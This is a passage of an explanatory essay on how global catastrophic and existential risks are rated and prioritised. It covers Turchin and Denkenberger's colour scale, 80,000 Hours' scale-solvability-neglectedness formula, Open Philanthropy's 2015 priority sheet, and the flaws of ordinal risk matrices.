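| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Failure to control advanced AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An extreme war footing, with the economy organised around survival | A world war about to begin, as in the Cuban missile crisis |

Most of the bands span a factor of 100, because the two authors think no one can estimate these threats more precisely than to an order of magnitude. They also argue that more precision would rarely matter, since people would respond in much the same way to a 5% chance of an asteroid impact as to a 25% chance, although their own scale rates the first orange and the second red. The red band spans only a factor of ten, to distinguish more finely among the worst threats.

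The actions listed with each level are best read as a guide to how much effort a risk calls for. Population control would not make AI safer, so a person can agree with a red rating for AI and still reject the measures listed beside it.

Full-scale nuclear war can serve to show how a threat gets its colour:

1. The authors start with the chance of the event. They quote the range of 0.02–7% a year for accidental war between the United States and Russia, allow for nuclear winter and the collapse of civilisation, and arrive at roughly 10% for the century.
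2. They need a chance of extinction, and most people who imagine a nuclear war imagine survivors. They suppose that a collapse of civilisation has a one in ten chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might lack easily mined fuel, for example, or face a hostile climate. Ten per cent of 10% is 1%.
3. One per cent falls in the orange band, from 0.1% to 10%.
4. The rater can then adjust the colour for urgency. During a crisis like that of 1962, it would become purple.

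Turchin and Denkenberger assume that a disaster that kills a billion people or more without causing civilisation to collapse has at least a 1% chance of eventually leading to extinction. Multiplying their figures in the same way roughly reproduces the colours they chose for several other threats. The table is based on the assumption that each event does as much harm as they describe.

| Threat | Chance per century | Chance that it leads to extinction | Product | Their colour |
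|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shortfall in world food | 63% | 1% | 0.6% | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 10% | 10% | 1% | Orange |
| Natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Yellow |
| Global warming that kills a billion people | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | Yellow |
| Supereruption | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | Yellow |

The pandemic lies exactly on the line between yellow and orange, and the others fall inside the bands for their colours.

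The weakest figure in these calculations is the chance that a disaster leads to extinction, which is the authors' own judgement. They also quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that nobody would survive one severe nuclear winter at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Using his figures instead of one in ten lowers the product for nuclear war to between 0.0001% and 0.001%, which is green, or at most on the border of yellow. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, since Oman estimated deaths from the winter itself, while the one in ten includes cases where civilisation never recovers. Still, two raters who agreed on the chance of war could give it different colours.

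Forecasters would also have coloured some threats differently. Based on the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters would colour extinction through nuclear weapons yellow and nuclear experts would colour it orange, while both superforecasters and AI experts would colour extinction through AI orange. The comparison is rough because Turchin and Denkenberger estimate the probabilities in their fuller chart as if nobody did anything to prevent the harm, whereas the forecasters could take future prevention into account.

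### A colour without a probability

Turchin and Denkenberger coloured AI red without using multiplication, and their entry for it gives no probability. They write that AI is widely recognised as the most serious existential risk, and that it might spread through the universe and prevent other civilisations from appearing. They explicitly allow experts to agree on a colour when a threat's probability is unknown but other things about it are known.

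The fuller chart, which crosses probability with the size of the catastrophe, suggests a second route to red. In it, AI has a chance of between 1% and 10%, which would normally make it orange, but the catastrophe is the end of all life on Earth. Four threats share that row of the chart:

| Threat, each with a 1–10% chance per century | Size of the catastrophe | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | More than a billion deaths | Yellow |
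| Full-scale nuclear war | Collapse of civilisation | Orange |
| Synthetic biology | Human extinction | Orange |
| AI that does not share human aims | End of all life on Earth | Red |

As on the Torino scale, a worse outcome makes up for a lower probability. But the simpler table of colours lists the same threat beside a band of 10–100%. The word "red" alone could mean at least a 10% chance of extinction, a smaller chance of something even worse, or a consensus among experts that AI comes first.

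Raters have a reasonable case for colouring a threat without giving it a number. Estimates for AI have run from almost nothing to near certainty, and a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody had. Leaving AI off the chart would have been worse, because many readers would have taken the blank for a low rating. But nobody can check such a colour or say what evidence would change it. Astronomers knew in advance that 2024 YR4 would leave level 3 if its chance of hitting fell below 1%, but AI has no comparable threshold for moving from red to orange. A rater could reduce the problem by labelling the colour "red, by judgement" and listing the reasons.

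The paper also rates one risk higher than its calculated probability implies. It cites an estimate that puts the chance that one particle accelerator would create an object able to destroy the Earth at less than 2 in 100 million, which belongs in the white band. But it colours accelerator experiments green because future machines will be more powerful and an accident might affect other civilisations. The paper places few restrictions on such adjustments and leaves users of the scale to settle the rules in practice.

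Purple is the least clearly defined colour. The authors reserve it for extreme urgency, and found no purple risk when they wrote in 2017. Yet they also say that AI would qualify if people could be sure that human-level AI would appear within a hundred years and would probably turn out badly, even though that danger might be ninety years away. The forecasts of 2026 go a long way towards meeting the first condition, since even the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of general AI by 2100, but they don't address whether it would probably turn out badly.

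### Likelihood and concern rated separately

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rated threats in words in their 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, and judged likelihood over only the next five years. ScienceAlert reported their ratings in three groups, which fill three of the four cells in a two-by-two grid.

| | More likely within five years | Less likely within five years |
|---|---|---|
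| High risk | Natural pandemics, engineered pandemics, nuclear war | Catastrophic climate change, AI, failed attempts to engineer the climate |
| Low risk | | Asteroid impacts, supereruptions, unknown risks |

The news site chose the words "high risk" and "low risk". The right-hand column shows why a second judgement is useful. AI and asteroids were both unlikely to cause a catastrophe before 2021, so a rating based only on five-year likelihood would have been the same for both. The researchers clearly thought AI deserved more concern, perhaps because the danger was growing or because work on it had to begin early. If the two judgements are given separately, a reader can accept one and dispute the other, which is impossible with a single colour.

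The likelihood labels contain no numbers. Labmate Online's *What Are the Biggest Threats to the Future of Humanity?* quotes the description of both kinds of pandemic as having a "higher likelihood" over the five years than a large asteroid impact or a supereruption. That comparison would be true whether the chance of a catastrophic pandemic were 5% or 0.05%. A health minister would need to know the probability to decide how many vaccines to stockpile.

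Unknown risks fit badly in the bottom row. According to the report, many of the most important future risks may still be unknown, as nuclear weapons were at the start of the twentieth century. If so, a low rating can only mean that they are unlikely to strike within five years or that nobody knows what to do about them, not that they are harmless.

### What governments publish

Britain's National Risk Register scores risks for likelihood and severity and plots them on a risk matrix, a grid of 25 squares. For comparison with the six colours, the last column of this table gives the chance over a century for each likelihood band, assuming the yearly chance stays the same.

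| Likelihood score | Chance within five years | Equivalent over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 4% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 4–18% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 18–64% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 64–99.7% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 99.7% |

Turchin and Denkenberger's 10% food shortfall has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years, so it would score 3, just short of a 4. A supereruption and the impact of an asteroid three kilometres across would both score 1, although the eruption is more than 600 times as likely. Any threat with a chance below about 4% a century scores 1, which includes everything from white to the lower part of orange. Accidental nuclear war has an estimated chance of 0.02–7% a year, or 0.1–30% over five years, so it could score anything from 1 to 5.

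These bands suit the register's purpose. Emergency planners need to distinguish a flood they will probably face within five years from one they probably won't, but have little use for the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a million. The severity scores have a similar limit, since a national emergency can already earn a 5 and a catastrophe that killed most of humanity could score no higher. Many existential threats would therefore get the same scores, the lowest for likelihood and the highest for impact.

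The five-year period also matters. In February 2025, astronomers rated asteroid 2024 YR4 level 3 and were advising officials to pay attention to it, but its possible impact was almost eight years away, so its chance of hitting Earth within five years was zero. The British government assesses dangers that develop slowly in a separate process, but a possible impact on a known date in 2032 neither develops slowly nor falls within the five-year period.

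American assessments condense each risk less. In its assessment for the US government, RAND (2024) summarised each threat, giving its likelihood and consequences "where feasible", its causes, the main uncertainties, and a judgement of whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising in recent years and would probably continue to rise.

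None of the other scales records a trend of this kind. Two threats can both be rated orange while one is shrinking and the other doubles every few years, though an official might reasonably treat them very differently. RAND's format also lets the researchers include a threat without giving its likelihood, as they did for AI. The drawback is that the summaries don't show which threat is worst, so a minister, or more likely an adviser, has to weigh likelihood against harm and trend, and may do so less carefully than Binzel did and without publishing the method.

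The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine, uses the Doomsday Clock to express the danger to the whole world as a time before midnight. A board of experts decides the setting by judgement. Turchin and Denkenberger call the clock the only existing general scale for several global risks. They say it mainly covers nuclear war and climate change, and think it communicates only emotional impact.

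That verdict is a little harsh, because a board can consider things that no formula includes, such as the collapse of a treaty or a leader's temper. But the setting is neither a probability nor a date. Two minutes to midnight does not mean twice the danger of four minutes, and the hands may not move if one threat grows while another shrinks. A change in the setting by itself shows only that the board is more or less worried than before.

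## Turning a risk level into a priority for work

Anyone setting priorities has to estimate what more work on a threat would accomplish, as well as how bad the threat is. Thousands of people may already work on the most dangerous threat, or nobody may know how to reduce it. Extra money could then achieve more against a lesser threat that hardly anyone has studied.

### Good done per extra dollar

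The best-known formula for this comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which refines an approach that Coefficient Giving created:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Each factor is a ratio, and each answers a plain question.

- **Scale** is good done ÷ % of the problem solved. How much better would the world be if the whole problem went away?
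- **Solvability** is % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources. If people doubled the effort they direct at the problem, what share of the rest would they solve?
- **Neglectedness** is % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar. How much do people already spend? A gift of $1 million is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million a year, but only 0.01% for a field with $10 billion.

When a rater multiplies the three ratios, "% of the problem solved" cancels between the first and second, and "% increase in resources" cancels between the second and third, leaving good done per extra dollar. The formula works equally well for an extra worker.

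The rater must define the problem in the same way throughout. Counting the harm from all pandemics, but only the money spent on preventing engineered ones, would make the problem look larger and more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours also warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so "malaria" will usually look more pressing than "global health".

When it scores neglectedness, the charity counts only work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem. Little money goes directly to preventing ageing, for example, although much biomedical research helps indirectly. This indirect help lowers the solvability score instead, because others will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

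### Adding scores instead of multiplying

Some problems can receive thousands of times as much spending as others, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so raters can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors.

A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, 14 if by one point, and two points fewer for each further tenfold drop. Neglectedness runs from 0, for a field that receives $100 billion a year, to 12, for one that receives $100,000 or less. Solvability is 8 if doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, 6 if it would solve a tenth and 4 if it would solve a hundredth. Here are two invented threats, with their scores in brackets.

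| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it causes extinction | 1% (14) | 0.1% (12) |
| Yearly spending against it | $10 billion (2) | $10 million (8) |
| Share that doubling the effort would solve | 1% (4) | 1% (4) |
| Total score | 20 | 24 |

Threat A is ten times as dangerous, but B scores four points higher, so the next dollar does a hundred times as much good against B. Calculating without logarithms gives the same result. Doubling the effort against A costs $10 billion and removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, while doubling it against B costs $10 million and removes 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of the benefit for a thousandth of the cost.

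That answer holds for the next dollar but not for the next $10 billion. Giving the whole $10 billion to B would double its budget about ten times. If each doubling solved another 1% of the problem, the gift would reduce risk by about 0.01 percentage points, the same as if it went to A.

The scores are rough, so 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is at least four points, and treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. It also adds as many as four points for personal fit, so someone unusually suited to a problem could reasonably choose it over one that scores four points higher. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that, by the charity's 2016 scores, work on AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries. The charity doubts that the largest gaps in its scores are real, partly because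 a very high score may be a mistake.

Value judgements affect priorities mainly through the estimate of scale. The charity's table equates a one-point cut in extinction risk with saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Someone who gave less weight to future generations would choose a different exchange rate, and could reverse the order of an extinction risk and a disease while accepting the same probabilities.

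How neglected a risk appears depends on which spending the rater counts. The spending figures below come from the 2026 career guide by 80,000 Hours. The last column converts the ratios to points, extending the scale below zero for climate change.

| Money counted | Climate change | Pandemics | Pandemics' lead in neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $6–10 billion a year | $1 billion | 1.6–2 points |
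| All spending | $1.6 trillion | Probably under $10 billion | At least 4.4 points |

When raters count all spending, pandemics are so far ahead that neglectedness alone settles the comparison, if the other two factors are equal. The comparison is close if they count only philanthropy. Neither count is wrong, but the choice can decide the result, so a rating is incomplete if it doesn't state which count was used.

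### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems in 2026

80,000 Hours has since stopped using numerical scores for its list. Arden, the charity's website director at the time, wrote that staff had not really been basing their views on the calculations, and that the numbers suggested more precision than they had. The three factors still guide the ranking. One "point person", Arden at that time, starts from the previous list and combines the answers to the charity's surveys using judgement rather than a vote.

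In April 2026 80,000 Hours listed these core problems, in order:

1. Loss of control of advanced AI
2. Extreme concentration of power
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Conflict between great powers
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

Likelihood explains little of this order. The career guide puts the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people this century at about the same level as that of a large-scale nuclear war or warming above 6°C. It ranks pandemics above both because an engineered one could kill over 90% of humanity, far less money goes to preventing the worst cases, and useful measures are known. These include monitoring waste water for rapidly multiplying genetic material, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light.

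80,000 Hours ranks concentration of power second, although it knows even less about this risk. When it added AI-enabled power grabs to the list in June 2025, it said it was unsure how likely or severe they would be. It thought an extra person might still do more good there than on AI takeover, because so few people worked on the problem. It also said the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it. An organisation can therefore give a risk high priority in order to find out whether it is serious.

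The order also depends on how many people work on each problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned with human intentions and under control. If that number rose to 100,000, AI's neglectedness score would fall by four points, even if AI were just as dangerous. The charity accepts this and says that its list would have to change completely if everyone followed it.

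Readers with other values can partly reorder the charity's list for themselves. The charity says that someone who rejected its views on transformative AI, catastrophic risks, future generations and uncertain projects would rank factory farming and global health higher. Someone who also gave no moral weight to animals might put global health first. But someone who cared only about humans alive today and expected human-level AI by 2030 could plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top.

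The lower half of the list deserves less trust than the upper half. Since April 2025 the charity has focused on AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its rankings of global health and climate change are based mainly on older research.

### Open Philanthropy's priorities in early 2015

A foundation choosing grants faces a narrower question than a career adviser, because it needs projects it can fund. In early 2015, Open Philanthropy published a sheet that gave each threat a risk level, a judgement of the opportunities left for a donor, and a priority from 1 (highest) to 5. It also recorded how much each field needed a full-time specialist. Ten of the entries follow.

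| Threat | Priority | Risk level | Opportunities | Need for a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Low |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Few suitable | High |
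| Food security | 3 | Medium, highly uncertain | Highly uncertain | Low |
| Climate change, apart from geoengineering | 4 | Medium-high | Few suitable | High |
| Large volcanic eruptions | 4 | Low | Few suitable | Low but uncertain |
| Near-Earth asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate | |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong | |

The priorities follow the risk levels only loosely, and several threats seem to be out of order.

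**Biosecurity ranked above AI, although both had the same risk level.** Staff were fairly convinced that donors could improve the world's preparations for pandemics. They were less sure what remained to fund in AI, because the entrepreneur Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on its risks. Biosecurity was by far the more crowded field by total spending. Berger had put the US government's biosecurity funding at about $5 billion in 2012, which is 500 times Musk's commitment. That difference would lower biosecurity's score by more than five points on 80,000 Hours' scale. But he had found only one American foundation active in the field, and he thought that a donor might influence how the government spent its much larger sum.

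The specialist column also helps explain biosecurity's place. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to making a "big bet" (a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire) within six months. Biosecurity was complicated enough to need a specialist, so the goal listed for it on the sheet was to hire one, while the goal for AI was to monitor the field. These priorities were partly a work plan for a small staff, and another funder with the same view of the risks might have ordered them differently.

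**Geomagnetic storms shared second place with AI, although their risk level was much lower.** These disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field, caused by eruptions on the Sun, can damage power grids. Berger had found very different estimates of the damage from a storm of the size expected about once in 200 years. One consultant warned of a global blackout lasting years, while another source expected about a tenth of Americans to lose power for between two weeks and two years. Open Philanthropy had asked the researcher David Roodman to look into the disagreement, and did not expect to fund more than research on the grid until it had an answer. Finishing an inexpensive investigation can be a sensible priority even if the threat may turn out to be modest, but the ranking of 2 does not distinguish this kind of priority from a large programme of grants.

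**Nuclear weapons and climate change ranked below the storms despite a higher risk level**, because other donors had already taken many of the opportunities. Berger's impression was that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change, tens of millions on nuclear security, and no more than single-digit millions on any other global catastrophic risk. He thought nuclear weapons could do as much extreme harm as his leading candidates, but left them out because the field was crowded.

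Nuclear weapons and climate change have identical entries in all three columns, yet their priorities differ by one. The sheet's notes suggest that the difference comes from funding. Some experts thought that nuclear policy work in the United States lacked money, and hardly anyone funded it in other countries, though such work would be very difficult there. The notes describe clean technology, adaptation and carbon pricing as generally well funded. Staff therefore planned to watch for an outstanding nuclear grant but not to look for climate grants.

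Staff rated geoengineering, which mostly means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, separately from the rest of climate policy. Berger had found only about $10 million a year in research funding for it worldwide. Staff gave geoengineering priority 2 and the rest priority 4. Geoengineering did not get priority 1 because the field was so small that a specialist might have had to persuade researchers to enter it.

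**Asteroids received the lowest priority, although they offered donors better opportunities than volcanic eruptions did.** Berger believed that the remaining risk from asteroids and comets was ten to a hundred times smaller than the risk from eruptions that would do similar harm. In practice, the difference between priorities 4 and 5 was slight, because staff planned only to keep an eye on volcanic risk.

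Antibiotic resistance had opportunities as strong as those for biosecurity but still got a 5. Berger doubted that it could threaten civilisation, since humanity had managed without antibiotics until about 1940, and he expected others to act as the problem grew. Open Philanthropy ranked a threat lower if either a massive global disruption was highly unlikely or it had found less work that was useful and still needed funding. Under the three-factor formula, by contrast, a very high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another.

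The sheet's main advantage is that readers can see which judgement to dispute. Someone who thought nuclear policy was badly underfunded could change one entry and argue for a higher priority without changing the risk level. The weakness is that all the entries are informal, and the likelihoods behind them are phrases such as "highly uncertain but plausible".

### A disagreement over AI

The staff had not agreed about AI a few months earlier. In his 2014 post, Berger ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third, and expected AI to receive less money than the other two. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen any credible researchers defend that view in a rigorous public assessment, and thought one might be worth funding even if it showed that the majority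 was right.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, the charity evaluator where the project began, added a note to the post saying that he considered AI substantially more promising than Berger did. He accepted that most experts saw little useful preparation to do yet, but thought the stakes justified the work even if it had a fairly low chance of helping. He guessed that people were inactive because nobody had taken up a reasonable chance to help, rather than because they had good reason to think that action could wait.

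The two men therefore disagreed more about what to infer from other people's inaction than about how dangerous AI was. Someone who trusts the experts may take the lack of work on a problem as a sign that nothing useful can be done, while someone who doesn't may see a chance to contribute. Berger had himself explained that a whole society might overlook catastrophic risks without good reason, because much of the benefit of preventing them goes to future people, who cannot reward anyone for it, and the rest is spread among too many people for any one group to campaign for it.

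At the start of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, held a conference on AI, which two people attended for Open Philanthropy. An open letter afterwards persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff that a wide range of experts thought the risks worth researching, and AI moved up to share second place. The letter had strengthened the case that AI was important, but Musk's $10 million, which followed it, weakened the case that AI was neglected. The rating could reflect both changes because it recorded risk and opportunities separately.

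### Does neglectedness count for too much?

Critics think that followers of the formula too often dismiss a problem because other people are working on it. *Against neglectedness* cites 80,000 Hours' old profile of climate change, which listed the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government spent on the problem as an argument against working on it. The essay points out that an entrepreneur would hardly treat a large injection of cash into an industry as a reason to stay away.

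One objection is mathematical. If the middle terms cancel, the essay argues, they add nothing, and the rater might as well estimate good done per dollar directly. The reply in *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness) is that the formula is an instance of the chain rule from calculus. If *G* is good done, *P* the share of the problem solved, *R* the resources and *x* the money a donor adds, then

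d*G*/d*x* = d*G*/d*P* × d*P*/d*R* × d*R*/d*x*

Because the terms cancel, the three parts always make up the whole. Splitting a quantity is useful when its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. This is often true for catastrophic risks, since few people have any intuition about how much extinction risk $1,000 would remove. When there is good evidence about what the next dollar would achieve, the direct estimate is better.

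The essay also notes that the percentage increase is infinite if nobody has spent anything on a problem. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

A more important objection concerns diminishing returns: each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Critics say that this assumption is built into the formula. *Responding to various criticisms* replies that the formula works with a returns curve of any shape. Two problems of equal scale, scored on the charity's tables, show that the reply is correct, and also what the danger is.

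| | Field with $10 million a year | Field with $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | 8 | 4 |
| Solvability if returns are logarithmic | 4 (doubling solves 1%) | 4 (doubling solves 1%) |
| Total | 12 | 8 |
| Solvability if returns are constant | 4 (doubling solves 1%) | 8 (doubling solves 100%) |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

With constant returns, the crowded field's higher solvability exactly offsets its lower neglectedness, so the two fields get the same overall score, as they should. But the rater has to notice that doubling a budget of $1 billion achieves a hundred times as much as doubling one of $10 million. A rater who gives both fields a 4 for solvability out of habit has unintentionally assumed logarithmic returns.

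Several kinds of problem might not follow the logarithmic pattern:

- Some have set-up costs. *A cause can be too neglected* recommends asking how much good would follow once someone had paid them. The first dollar for a new research field may achieve almost nothing.
- Some have an S-shaped curve, with slow early progress, rapid growth and then a levelling off. Feng gives the example of solar power, which still had room to grow although investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025.
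- Some pay off only at the end. *Against neglectedness* mentions safe AI and the elimination of an infectious disease, where a solution that is 90% complete may be worth very little. Tracking asteroids is the opposite, since every orbit that astronomers work out removes a little of the risk.

80,000 Hours answers the last of these by scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, so research that will either succeed or fail can still earn a solvability score. That helps only if someone can estimate the chance of success. For solar power, returns may still be rising, but a donor's dollar adds little if commercial investors would have paid anyway.

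Even where returns diminish, the less crowded field may not be the better choice. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this point in general terms. Suppose, for example, that the first dollar in one field did 100 units of good and the latest did 50, while the first dollar in another, almost empty field would do 10. A dollar in the crowded field would still do about five times as much good. Large problems may also have more easy work to do, as *Against neglectedness* argues by comparing global governance with the elimination of a single parasitic disease.

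A field can also be short of workers but not money, or the reverse. In a comment under the essay, a member of 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, one more worker adds twice as much as before. By that reasoning, Musk's $10 million could have made AI safety less attractive to the next donor but more attractive to the next researcher.

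The essay's final objection is that the formula treats people as interchangeable, when a few exceptional people do much of the work on most problems. The charity replied that its score for personal fit already allows for a hundredfold difference. Its staff member also granted that such objections probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but did not think they reversed the order.

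The critics have the stronger argument about practice. Knowing how much people spend on a problem helps a rater sort through dozens of unfamiliar ones, but it is only indirect evidence of what the next dollar would buy. Open Philanthropy's sheet had no separate column for neglectedness. Staff asked what opportunities remained, which accounts for other people's spending without assuming that every crowded field has run out of good projects.

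### When the factors overlap

80,000 Hours acknowledges that raters who use the three factors informally can also count one fact three times. For example, a rater might call supervolcanic eruptions neglected because nobody has built a worldwide warning system, severe because people would have no warning, and solvable because building the system is an obvious step. The exact definitions make this mistake harder to make. To give a high solvability score, the rater has to show that doubling the present budget would remove a sizeable share of the danger, and doubling a tiny budget may not pay for a warning system.

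Definitions do not remove another kind of overlap, which arises when the factors are uncertain and depend on one another. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be one of two things:

- very dangerous and hard to make safe, so that solving the problem is worth 10 units of good and doubling the effort solves 1% of it;
- less dangerous and easier to make safe, so that solving the problem is worth 1 unit and doubling the effort solves 10%.

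Doubling the effort does 0.1 units of good in either case. But a rater who averages each factor before multiplying gets a scale of 5.5 units and a solvability of 5.5%, and so estimates about 0.3 units, three times too many. If the more dangerous case were also the easier one to solve, averaging first would make the estimate too low.

*Responding to various criticisms* concedes that the factors are not independent but says the effect is overblown. In this example, the error is about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, well within the range the charity treats as a close call. The error grows if the cases are further apart, as they may be for AI. Multiplying the factors within each case before averaging the results corrects the error, as it does for forecasts of separate steps.

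## Testing whether the rating can be trusted

Raters can test whether their ranking of threats depends on choices that could reasonably have been different, such as where one level ends, what number stands for "high", and who sits on the panel. If a different choice reverses the order of two threats, the evidence did not settle that order. This is a more modest test than checking the ranking against actual catastrophes, which raters cannot wait for.

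Ordinal ratings need this test most, because levels such as "low" and "high" rank risks without showing how far apart they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with such ratings and argues for abandoning risk matrices. Its examples come from fields such as car safety, but many of the problems are arithmetical, so they affect ratings of any threat.

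### Wide bands and sharp borders

On the six-colour scale, orange covers chances of extinction from 0.1% to 10% a century. A threat at 0.11% gets the same colour as one at 9%, which is about 82 times as likely. But a threat at 9.9% is orange and one at 10.1% is red, although nobody could estimate the chances precisely enough to tell the two apart.

Krisper calls the first fault "range compression", and it leaves many threats unranked. Turchin and Denkenberger colour four threats orange (nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and a large food shortfall), so their colours don't rank these four against each other. The same thing happens with real data. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used a matrix to rate twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The infections rated "low" had calculated risks from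 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

When ranks have sharp borders, a small difference in judgement can lead to much more work. Engineers who follow the car-safety standard ISO 26262 add up ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and the total determines how strict a class of safety requirements they must meet. One exposure rank is for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next is for those that an average driver meets once a month or more. The standard's examples don't make clear which rank fits a situation that arises eight times a year. Krisper says that moving a borderline case from the strictest class to the one below can halve the work of developing the product.

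To test whether a rating can be trusted, a rater can compare each estimate with the nearest cut-off, then move the cut-off by as much as the estimate might be wrong and see whether the rating changes. On Turchin and Denkenberger's figures, a severe natural pandemic lies on the border between yellow and orange, so a very small shift could change its colour. Their rating for nuclear war, based on an estimate of 1%, looks more reliable because the border would have to move tenfold to change the colour. However, using Luke Oman's estimates for nuclear winter would also change it.

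### When a grid reverses the order

A risk matrix can also put threats in the wrong order. The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns, with likelihood and harm each measured from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A threat below 0.5 on both is rated "low", a threat above 0.5 on both is rated "high", and any other threat is rated "medium".

| | Likelihood | Harm | Expected loss (likelihood × harm) | Level |
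|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2401 | Low |
| Threat B | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | Medium |

Threat A has about 47 times the expected loss of threat B, but a lower level.

The risk analyst Tony Cox made this fault widely known. Krisper retells one of his examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, yet an American military standard would arguably rate the first "medium" and the second "high".

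The cause is geometric. All threats with the same expected loss *r* lie on the curve likelihood = *r* / harm, which slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells run straight up or straight across. No arrangement of cells can follow the curves. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what Cox thought a matrix could still reasonably offer:

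- Every threat at the top level should have a higher expected loss than every threat at the bottom level.
- A small rise in likelihood and harm should not take a threat from the bottom level to the top without passing through a middle one.
- Threats with equal expected losses should get the same level, at least at the two extremes.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with three levels meets all these requirements. The left column and the bottom row must be low, the top right cell high, and the other three cells medium. A two-by-two grid cannot meet the second requirement.

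This result is a problem for anyone rating existential threats. If the three likelihood bands are equally wide, the bottom row covers every probability up to 33%. Nearly all existential threats fall in that row, so they would be rated "low" however much harm they could do.

Bands that grow by a constant factor work better. If each band of likelihood and harm is ten times as high as the one below, expected losses within a single cell can differ by up to a factor of 100. When the likelihood and harm steps are added together, a threat that is one step higher may still have the smaller expected loss, but a threat that is at least two steps higher cannot.

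Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, concludes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. In the two-by-two grid, only a comparison between "low" and "high" is certain to be right, because every low hazard has an expected loss below 0.25 and every high hazard has one above it. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, a random pair has a one in eight chance (2 × ¼ × ¼) of containing one of each.

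Cox's most striking result is that a matrix can do worse than chance. This can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more harmful threats are also the less likely ones. As Vatanpour and his co-authors explain, Cox used the relationship

likelihood = *z* − harm

With *z* set at 0.75, for example, the two-by-two grid gives these levels:

| Harm | Likelihood | Expected loss | Level |
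|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every threat rated low on this line has an expected loss above 0.125, and every threat rated medium has one below it. Someone who used the grid to judge which of two such threats, one medium and one low, had the larger expected loss would be wrong every time and would do better by tossing a coin. The same reversal occurs for any *z* between 0.5 and 1. If *z* is larger than 1, the line passes through the high cell instead of the low one, and the levels are in the right order.

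The frequency and severity of catastrophes are often negatively correlated. Large asteroids hit Earth less often than small ones, and people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. The blood infections fitted this pattern, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put them in the right order. Epstein–Barr virus, for example, was rated "medium" and had a calculated risk of 90, while no infection rated "low" had a risk above 3. Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They advise people to let matrices inform decisions but not drive them. Twelve infections are too few to show that reversals are rare, but they show that negative correlation doesn't always cause them.

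A rater can look for reversals by making rough estimates of each threat's likelihood and harm, multiplying the two, and comparing every pair of threats with different levels. If the rater cannot put any number on the harm, the matrix has no better basis for the comparison.

### Arithmetic on ranks

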